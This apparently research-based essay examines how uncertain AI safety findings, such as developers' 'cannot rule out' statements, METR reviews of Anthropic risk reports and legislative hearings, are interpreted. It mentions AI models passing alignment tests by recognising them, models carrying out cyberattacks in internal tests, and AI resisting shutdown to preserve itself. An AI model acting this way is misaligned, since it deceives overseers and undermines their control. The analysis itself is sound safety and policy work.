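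Samadi's main example is OpenAI's "Medium" risk rating for GPT-4o's ability to persuade. The model received this rating although its text only "marginally" crossed the threshold from low risk and its voice fell below the threshold. Samadi argues that readers may remember the "Medium" rating more easily than the qualification.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The levels are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and ASL-3 requires stronger protection against theft and misuse than ASL-2. Anthropic was concerned that a model might help someone make a biological or similar weapon.

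Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that dangerous. It applied the higher standard as a precaution because it could no longer exclude the possibility. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the company also hadn't ruled out that Opus 4 belonged at the lower level, ASL-2. Both statements were accurate, but a legislator who heard only that Anthropic couldn't rule out a weapons risk would probably be alarmed, and one who heard only that it couldn't rule out the lower level might wonder why it had added safeguards.

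OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" of this ability. It explained that earlier models had been close to the threshold. Later improvements might each look minor but together could move a model past it, and a developer that compared each model only with the one before might never notice.

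The test results were mixed:

- On questions about virology experiments, the agent scored above the average human expert but no higher than earlier models.
- On correcting errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.
- On ten very hard biology questions, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this comparison shows what the agent added and not how the two compare overall.

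Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could save people with laboratory experience days of research. It also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months, and beginners would still need practical skills. This evidence does not establish that a novice could succeed, but it would be hard to rule that out after reading all of it.

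An OpenAI employee said more bluntly in Fortune (2025) that the company couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Those safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and passing some of them to experts for review. OpenAI repeated the wording about definitive evidence almost exactly for GPT-5's reasoning model. By then the wording was close to a standard formula, and readers could no longer tell from it alone whether the evidence had become stronger.

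### A threshold crossed on expectation

The closest cases in 2026 concern AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could emerge faster than people can test for them. Anthropic's threshold is twice the pace of progress before AI began to help.

In its August 2026 risk report, the company concluded that it had not reached this threshold, but said it was less confident than before, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that models had saturated the company's best tests of research tasks, meaning they scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

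Testers who can't rule something out may still have good reasons to think it unlikely. METR, an outside evaluator, was also in this position before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not provide an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on previous trends, the model's occasional misreading of detailed instructions, and some information from Anthropic.

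METR later got much deeper access to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evidence appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even for those who could see it, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

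Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Its policy applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A legislator told only that "Anthropic has crossed its threshold" could easily believe that someone had measured a doubling.

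The doubt about Opus 4 concerned a model that already existed, whereas the November statement is a forecast that better tests of today's models can only partly check. Acting on forecasts can still be reasonable. Developers often watch for milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that both might appear together, or that the dangerous one might appear between two scheduled tests. A company that waited for a measured doubling before acting could discover the danger too late.

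### How METR could agree that risk was low

The August report also covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", a change SiliconANGLE links to cyberattacks that Anthropic's models carried out during internal tests. METR published its assessment of that part of the report on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

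METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Yet METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The two conclusions are consistent because a catastrophe needs both a model with harmful aims and a model able to act on them successfully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of harmful aims is between 1% and 30%, and that a model with such aims would have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then between one in 100,000 and three in 10,000, which is low at either end of the range even though misalignment has not been ruled out.

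If a later model with such aims would have a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, the same doubt about its aims gives a total risk between 0.2% and 6%. The evidence about misalignment is the same, but the uncertainty now matters a great deal. A conclusion of low risk that depends on limited abilities therefore has to be reassessed for each more capable model. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited abilities, in that case those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Tests can't firmly establish an upper bound on ability, so whether a model's abilities are limited is itself a judgement.

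The structure of Anthropic's argument shows why misalignment is harder to exclude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that severe misalignment that is present in all situations and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, each less confident than the conclusion, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Four moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could mislead people about both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and METR (2026) had raised it in March when it reviewed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

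The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that allowed the company to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, and a shorter summary would probably have left out either the criticism or the conclusion.

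### Four meanings of the phrase

"Cannot rule out" can describe at least four situations, and legislators would have reason to respond differently to each.

| Meaning | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is small, and testers can put a limit on it | No failures in 3,000 trials, which leaves rates up to 0.1% possible | What is the upper bound, and does the test resemble real use? |
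| Nobody can give a well-supported probability | Whether a model has harmful aims that its developers haven't noticed | How far apart are informed estimates, and what evidence would narrow the gap? |
| The model has nearly outgrown the test | METR's 38 tasks for Mythos 5 | How high did the model score, and is anyone building a harder test? |
| A rule requires safeguards unless the developer can exclude the danger | Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | What does the rule require, and how likely does the developer think the danger is? |

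One decision can combine several of these. OpenAI applied a precautionary rule to ChatGPT agent because the model was near a threshold, it already outscored most experts on some tests, and no one could say how often a real novice would succeed.

A legislator can also ask what result would have let the testers rule the danger out. If staying below a specific score on a specific test would have been enough, the model's failure to do so is information about that model. If no possible result would have been enough, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, including harmless ones, and a legislator learns nothing new from it.

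### Reports that do not explain their conclusions

Company reports often leave that question unanswered. Stein-Perlman examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 and concluded that the companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, but the company did not say why these results fell short of that threshold or what score would have crossed it. DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison.

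Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 had the same weakness. The company repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model less capable than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also found that when Anthropic released an earlier model, it described one biology test as saturated and so no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the test's threshold without mentioning the earlier warning.

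Some of the reported scores were probably too low. DeepMind first gave its model a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. On another set of research tasks, METR measured a score of 0.51 for a model that Anthropic had scored at 0.21. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should have explained why.

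One reader of the post replied that high thresholds may be justified because short tests leave out skills that real projects need, such as long-term memory, so a high score can overstate what a model can do. Full disclosure could also help attackers, which is why OpenAI withheld details of some attacks on ChatGPT agent. But a company can say which score would have changed its conclusion without publishing the test questions.

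Anthropic's August 2026 report partly addresses the criticism, at least for misalignment, by breaking the argument into eight numbered claims and listing its limitations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still found that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. Cotra also wrote that when models do well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made them safer or only taught them to pass.

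In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, except where publication would be dangerous, and have outside experts review them. Development would halt if the defence was inadequate. They also say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a legislature that adopted the whole proposal might stop much of the most advanced work. It could instead adopt only the disclosure requirement, which would still show legislators whether "cannot rule out" came from a hard test, a weak one or no test.

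## Why do legislators ask for guarantees, and when is it reasonable?

A legislator can understand all of this and still ask a company to guarantee that its system is safe, partly because most people value certainty much more than near-certainty. The way hearings work and who gets blamed after a disaster give politicians further reasons to ask for guarantees. There are also good arguments for demanding strong proof from AI developers.

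### The price of certainty

People give too much weight to outcomes they consider certain, compared with outcomes that are only probable. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) called this the certainty effect in *Prospect Theory*. In one of their experiments, 95 people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of people took the sure 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both chances by four, which kept their ratio the same but left neither option certain. Now 65% of people chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

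"Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk" described an insurance policy that cost half the usual premium but had only an even chance of covering a loss, and 80% of the students surveyed didn't want it. An AI safeguard that works most of the time offers the same sort of partial protection.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, put a price on the effect. Interviewers at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, asked over 1,500 consumers how much extra they would pay for a safer insecticide or toilet cleaner. Adults without young children considered a $10 insecticide that caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 skin poisonings for every 10,000 bottles. Their average answers imply these values for each step towards zero:

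| Change in each type of poisoning, per 10,000 bottles | Extra price people would pay |
|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 |

Each step prevents the same number of poisonings, but people valued the last step about seven times as highly as the one before. Parents of young children, who considered child poisonings instead of skin poisonings, said they would pay 54 cents for the middle step and $5.71 for the last. The payments were hypothetical and the study tested whether the effect exists, so the pattern matters more than the exact amounts.

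Some of this premium may be sensible. Viscusi and colleagues point out that someone who faces no risk can stop worrying and thinking about it. Similarly, a legislature that knew for certain that no AI model could help make a bioweapon could save the money it spends on monitoring for that danger and preparing for an attack, but it would still need to spend that money if it had only a company's assurance.

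The consumers also reacted strongly to new risks. When interviewers described a version that caused one more injury of each type per 10,000 bottles, up to three-quarters of the people in a group refused to buy it at any discount. Legislators who judge AI this way would be much stricter about a risk it adds than about an equal risk people already live with.

### Zero-risk bias among legislators

Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one small risk over making a larger reduction in total risk. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested for it with a question about two landfills. One would cause eight cases of cancer a year in a large city, and the other would cause four in a smaller city. Respondents ranked three clean-up plans. Two prevented six cases and left some risk in both cities. The third eliminated the risk in the smaller city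 but, in one version of the question, prevented only five cases overall. In that version it was the worst plan, yet 42% of respondents did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first.

The study is especially relevant because some respondents were legislators. Baron and colleagues sent 1,170 questionnaires to members of the US Congress and state legislatures, and others to judges, economists, environmentalists, company executives and waste experts. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least. But only 104 (8.9%) of the legislators' questionnaires came back, and staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. The result shows that some legislative offices share the bias, but not how common it is among legislators.

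The landfill question also gave everyone exact figures. In real life, someone who distrusts the figures has a reason to prefer a complete clean-up, because an inspector can more easily check that all the waste is gone than that the risk has been halved. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because no inspector can confirm that a failure rate is zero. A legislature that insisted on zero anyway, as some have done in law, might spend its whole testing budget on one rare failure and leave a more common one unexamined.

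Fear can strengthen the preference for zero risk. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) argues that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people's concern hardly varies with how likely the harm is. At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, said that the word people kept using about AI was "scary". AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told senators at the same hearing that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely but would not bring the risk to zero (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). A hundredfold reduction would be a major success, but a frightened listener might hear mainly that some risk would remain.

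### How well politicians handle probabilities

In the winter of 2021–22, a polling company asked 101 British members of parliament for the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 52% gave the right answer, 25%, and 32% said 50%. The public did worse, with one in four of 2,001 adults answering correctly, according to the society's *Heads or tails* (2022).

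In 2011, 40% of 97 MPs got a similar question right. With samples this small, the 12-point improvement since then could easily be due to chance. Masters explains in *Behind the numbers* that the method also changed, from face-to-face interviews to an online survey.

The coin question tests whether people know how to multiply independent probabilities, the calculation behind the rule of three. But MPs rarely need to do that calculation alone, and another question in the survey is closer to what they face when they hear test results. The polling company Savanta (2022) asked for the probability that someone has a virus if a test's false-positive rate is one in 1,000. Only 16% of the MPs saw that they did not have enough information to answer.

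The reliability of a positive virus test depends on how common the virus is. Suppose a test never misses an infection and wrongly flags one uninfected person in 1,000. If one person in ten has the virus, a positive result is right about 99% of the time. If one person in 10,000 has it, a positive result is right only about 9% of the time. Likewise, a legislator who learns that a monitoring system wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 can't tell from that figure alone what share of its alarms are real.

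MPs may not realise that they need help with such questions. In the 2011 survey, about 75% said they felt confident with numbers, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?*

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to other citizens, and found the politicians at least as prone to common errors. The politicians were more inclined to stick with a failing course because of what they had already spent on it, and to favour an option labelled as the status quo. The wording of a choice also strongly affected how much risk they would accept. The tasks did not involve safety evidence, but if the preference for the status quo carries over, a legislator might demand a guarantee for a new AI system while asking much less of an equally risky one already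 in use.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to measure how far policymakers, practitioners and researchers changed their beliefs after seeing results from studies of aid programmes. Participants tended to ignore how wide the range of uncertainty around a result was, an error Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. Someone who made this error with AI tests would treat a measured failure rate of 0.1% the same whether it came from 3,000 trials or 3 million.

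The participants also changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad. That would make officials too easily reassured, and so less likely to demand guarantees. The finding may not apply to legislators, who are elected and who, when considering AI, are thinking about disasters rather than school attendance or incomes. These studies give good reason to think that politicians often misread uncertain evidence, though simple aids can help. They are weaker evidence that politicians ask for guarantees because they misread it.

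### Blame and the public record

Even a legislator who understands statistics well could have political reasons to ask for a guarantee. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians often care more about avoiding blame for losses than about getting credit for gains, because voters react more strongly to losses. People who would have benefited from an AI system may never know it if the legislature blocks the system, but if the legislature allows one that later kills someone, the victim's family will ask who let it happen. A legislator who obtained a guarantee can then blame the company that gave it.

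Hearing timetables also encourage simple questions. At the 2023 Senate hearing, senators questioned three witnesses in seven-minute rounds. When Marsha Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No", and Blackburn went straight on to ask whether Congress would have to act. An honest answer about a failure rate has to include the test conditions, the number of trials and the upper bound. Such an answer could take up much of the seven minutes and leave the senator without a conclusion to use in the next question.

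Senators also want commitments they can come back to later. The witnesses were under oath, and Blumenthal twice noted "for the record" that they were nodding. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described how the company treats its contract workers, Josh Hawley replied, "certainly we want to hold you to that".

Asking a company for a guarantee works well for promises about conduct, which a later committee can check. A promise that nothing will go wrong is less useful, since it makes an accident less likely only if it leads the company to take more care. Even a refusal to promise anything can be useful, because it goes on the record and a legislator can cite it in support of a stricter law.

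### Why developers might bear the burden of proof

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted for the same hearing, lists nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as products that governments regulate fairly successfully. In each case the provider has to show that the product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. Russell wanted the same rule for AI and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

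When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose the legal limit is one failure in 10,000 uses, and a system has completed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 1,000, so the trials can't establish whether it meets the limit. The company may release the system if the regulator has to prove that it exceeds the limit, but if the company has to prove that it meets the limit, it first needs about 27,000 more trials without a failure.

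One argument for putting the burden on developers is that some harm is irreversible. Amodei told the senators that testers would probably, at least once, judge a system safe and be wrong, so there should be a way to recall or modify it. A recall works well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it can't undo a pandemic or retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded. When a mistake would be permanent, regulators can't rely on correcting it after release, so they need stronger evidence beforehand.

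Developers also know much more about their systems than anyone else, and they choose most of the tests. Blumenthal compared Anthropic, which had spent months working with biosecurity experts, to another company that had apparently used graduate students for the same job. No law at the time required either approach. If the regulator has to prove danger, a company can benefit from careless testing because it will find fewer problems. Requiring the company to prove safety should make careless testing count against it. The company would still be tempted to pick tests it expects to pass, so this requirement works only if outsiders can examine the choice of tests.

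Who must prove that a system is safe is a separate question from how strong the proof must be. A legislature could put the whole burden on developers and still ask only for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a stated limit. A guarantee that nothing will go wrong requires certainty, which no developer can provide, so demanding one is in effect a ban.

In his testimony, Russell was willing to accept a ban where developers can't show safety, but he also valued general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion, so a ban could be costly. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps to find a treatment. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest where the possible disaster is much worse than what people would lose by waiting.

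Russell also conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival. In the testimony, Russell instead proposed banning particular behaviours, including self-replication, breaking into other computers, helping people make biological weapons and defaming real people. A company would have to withdraw any system that did one of these things. Russell called such rules necessary for safety but not sufficient.

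At the hearing, Russell added that the recall should last until the company could demonstrate that the system "will never do that again". No number of clean trials can demonstrate that. ChatGPT had already made false accusations against real people, so the rule, applied literally, would have taken it off the market, and testing alone could not have brought it back. Russell answered that the threat of going out of business would push companies to understand their systems or redesign them to be understandable.

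### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Russell told the senators that mathematical guarantees were better than "best-effort guarantees" and gave nuclear power as a model. He recalled that designers once had to show that a reactor would have at most one major core accident in 10,000 years, and that the limit was later tightened to one in a million years and then one in 10 million. Even this guarantee is an upper bound on a failure rate, so it would not satisfy a legislator who wants certainty.

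Russell and Bengio are among the authors of a research programme for giving AI systems such guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't provide them. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI spent months evaluating and whose safety measures users got around within a day of its release. Above some level of risk, they think, developers should have to demonstrate safety with three things:

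- a specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable
- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't

A proof can cover cases that no one has tested. Suppose a car's program takes the speed the driver requests and sends the engine that number or 30, whichever is lower. A tester could try a million requests without trying them all. But we can prove that the program never sends a number above 30, because the lower of two numbers is never above either of them.

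The car may still go faster than 30 down a steep hill, because the proof covered only the number. To prove something about the car, engineers need a world model that includes hills, brakes and tyres. They also have to decide whether 30 is slow enough, which no proof can settle. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, which in practice would often be a legislature's job.

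They also give a formula for what a proof is worth if the world model may be wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the probability that the system really meets the specification is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is one in a million, the probability of no failure is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only about 37% over a million. The proof may be flawless in both cases. Someone also has to estimate ε using evidence and judgement, as with the estimates in earlier safety reports.

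World models have already failed in practice. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by interfering with physical properties of the hardware. Human behaviour is even harder to model, and it can change in response to the system. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. They suggest that such cars monitor whether conditions still match the world model and switch to a backup system if they don't.

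For a chatbot, the specification may be the harder part. Whether advice is harmful can depend on who reads it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could specify something easier to measure, such as the absence of certain words, but a capable system might meet that specification and still give harmful advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model those assumptions are at least written down, so others can check them. That is an advantage over a company's general assurance. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee some kind of safety, probably nobody can ensure it by any other method. That may be true, but it supports their method only where a good enough model is possible.

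### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a great deal of specialist work, and they hoped that AI could do much of it. AI now does much of the work of proving results in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A month earlier, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced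 that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, had turned the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, into a computer-checked one in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

To trust such a proof without reading 17 million lines, a reader needs to trust the program that checks it, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be as short as a few hundred lines, and to confirm that it proves the right statement. A developer could therefore give a regulator a product with a proof, and the regulator could check the proof without trusting the developer or understanding how an AI found it. Russell went further and proposed computers that run only programs that come with a proof of their safety.

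Making proofs easier to produce makes the verifier much more practical, but it doesn't supply the specification or the world model. Mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis have an exact statement to prove, but nobody has an equally exact statement of "this model will never help a terrorist". The world model would also have to account for people trying to misuse the AI, a problem that doesn't arise with prime numbers. Large language models are themselves difficult to prove things about, because they consist of billions of numbers whose individual roles are mostly unknown. One way around this is to have AI write ordinary software, along with a proof that it works, and to use that software wherever a failure would be most dangerous.

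So whether a demand for proof is reasonable depends on what the proof would have to assume. The first two examples below come from Dalrymple and colleagues' list of tasks simple enough to attempt soon.

| What a legislator might want proved | What the proof would have to assume |
|---|---|
| Nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials | The hardware works as described, and nobody has stolen the credentials |
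| A DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens | The list of pathogens is complete, and nobody has altered the machine |
| A self-driving car avoids collisions in specified conditions | The models of roads, weather and other drivers are accurate |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Harm has an exact definition, and the world model predicts what each reader will do |

A legislature could require a proof for the DNA synthesiser and have biologists keep the list up to date. Requiring a proof for the chatbot would amount to a ban, so a legislature that doesn't want a ban would have to decide what failure rate it will accept and how the developer must show that the chatbot meets it.

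## How have uncertain findings been read in legislative hearings?

Most legislators learn about safety evidence from a witness, and most voters from a journalist who heard the witness. The conditions under which a finding holds can be lost at either step, sometimes because the witness omits them.

A few well-known cases, from AI and from older controversies over beef and nuclear power, can show how uncertain findings are misunderstood in hearings, but not how often. They are not a systematic sample, because people remember the hearings that went badly, and those in which everyone understood the evidence rarely make the news.

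### An answer without a number

At the New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Julie Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", as Izaguirre reported for the Associated Press. Menin could have been asking how likely the worst case is or how much damage it would do. The quoted question also has no time frame, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is far more urgent than a 5% chance by 2100.

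Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI took a question to be about probability and answered, "I don't know". Dwyer added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called the response "flippant at best".

Dwyer's answer is easier to defend than that reaction suggests. Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, even a 1% chance means over 80 million deaths on average. Someone who already wants the strictest possible rules doesn't need to know whether the figure is 1% or 20%.

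But Menin had a good reason to ask, because the council was considering ten bills and the value of a law depends on the size of the risk. A law that halved the risk would remove ten percentage points if the risk were 20%, but only half a point if it were 1%. Dwyer's answer also raised the question of why OpenAI is still building more powerful models if even a 1% risk is unacceptable and the company doesn't know whether the risk is below that. Dwyer's condition that developers need an "extremely strong case" for human control partly answers this, but the council would have to see the case to judge it.

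In Izaguirre's account, Dwyer then said that the percentage didn't matter but the commitment to safety did. This shorter version left out the most important qualifier, that all three levels were unacceptable, and the omission was Dwyer's, not a journalist's. Without that qualifier, "the percentage chance doesn't matter" could come from someone who thinks the danger is trivial.

Some coverage changed the exchange further. Twin Cities News Talk reported that Menin made the remark because an OpenAI executive could not give a number. Readers would conclude that Menin had called it flippant not to know the number, when Dwyer had also dismissed the number as unimportant.

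Stan and Gioino both wrote that the companies could not say how large the risk was, which matches Dwyer's "I don't know". By contrast, Edwards's (2026) piece for the New York news site Hell Gate, *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, had a headline accusing the executives of trying to "Evade City Council's Safety Questions". "Evade" implies that the witnesses avoided answering on purpose, rather than that they did not know. McDonough's (2026) headline, *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*, fits either reading.

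### What happened to the warnings

Jacob Coxon's warning at the same hearing kept more of its qualifications. Coxon began, "On the current path, I think it is more likely than not" that people will lose control of AI, and added that this could end in extinction. Coxon made the forecast conditional on the current path, marked it as an opinion ("I think"), gave a probability for losing control, and described extinction only as a possibility.

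The headlines on Gioino's and Stan's articles gave the probability without the condition, although both articles quoted the sentence in full. The condition matters because Coxon was there to argue for changing the path. Without it, a warning about what will happen if nobody acts can look like a prediction of something nobody can prevent.

Izaguirre's paraphrase kept the condition, phrasing it as a lack of transparency and safeguards, but changed "more likely than not" to "more likely". "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, while "more likely" means only a higher probability than otherwise, so a rise from 1% to 2% would count. Izaguirre quoted Coxon's exact words immediately afterwards, so readers could correct the impression.

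Stan's article also carried a headline that former insiders warn humanity "may lose control of AI". The word "may" fits Coxon's estimate of more than a half and Alex Turner's of one in three, but it would fit an estimate of one in a million equally well.

In his best-known line, Daniel Kokotajlo told the council that the AI industry runs an unusually high risk, compared with other industries, of believing it has solved a problem when it has only applied duct tape. Gioino's headline, that safety fixes "may be" duct tape, also kept the uncertainty but left out the comparison with other industries, which council members could have looked into.

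According to the NYC Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams cited as evidence a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about how far an AI might go to preserve itself. Researchers take that worry seriously. They expect that systems with very different goals might all resist being switched off, because a system that is off can't achieve any goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. But Claude's written answers to one person's questions are weak evidence of what a model would do if it controlled a computer. Testers study that by giving a model a task and watching what it does.

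Williams also wanted the city to limit people's exposure to AI until someone has shown it to be safe. The statement sets no standard for showing this, so two council members could support it even if one would accept a failure rate below one in 1,000 and the other would accept no failures.

### One researcher's 10%

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post, in which Hubinger gave a personal estimate of the risk and described the risk from models that already existed as "low". The worry was about rapid advances and AI that improves itself.

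Two other outlets each reported the figure in different words, Fox Business in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* and AJ Bell in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
| PinkNews, headline | "More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans in next 10 years" |
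| Fox Business, headline | AI "has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'" |
| AJ Bell, article | "a greater than 10% chance it could pose a species-ending risk" |

All of the coverage repeated the 10% figure. Both headlines accurately attributed it to an Anthropic researcher but left out "I personally think". Without those words, readers could easily assume that the researcher was reporting a research result. AJ Bell still presented the figure as a belief, but changed it from the chance of extinction to the chance of posing a risk of extinction. That is a weaker claim, because something that poses a risk may never do any harm.

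The three later versions all leave out the point about existing models, which is probably the most useful part for someone writing a law. Hubinger considers the risk from models already on sale low, so a law would have to cover the development of new ones to address the risk above 10%.

The estimate soon reached the House of Commons. According to AJ Bell, Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions about the dangers of AI and acknowledged "risks to national security". Those risks include a hostile state using AI to attack a power grid, which could happen without any danger of extinction. Burnham was therefore neither accepting nor rejecting the 10% figure, but the headline paired it with his words.

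PinkNews reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was "shocked" by the posts and suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing by companies preparing to sell shares. So some people may have taken the estimate for a measurement and others for advertising, and neither group would have had much reason to ask what Hubinger based it on.

### The Commons committee

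On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three panels. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists former insiders and other researchers at two o'clock, the four companies at three, and the AI Security Institute with senior officials at four. The first two panels had four witnesses each, which allowed about 15 minutes per witness, including questions. All four company witnesses worked on policy.

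Kokotajlo, who testified again, said that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". Koopman (2026) reported this under the headline *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, which changed "risk tolerance" to "risks". Risk tolerance is how much risk someone is willing to accept. A driver who would happily overtake on a blind bend has a high risk tolerance, even while driving on an empty road. The headline turned Kokotajlo's judgement about the companies' attitude into one about the size of the danger.

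A company's tolerance for risk is connected to the danger itself, because a company that tolerates more risk will probably take more. To learn about that tolerance, legislators could ask for records of past release decisions and see what evidence satisfied the company, but they would need test results to learn about the danger.

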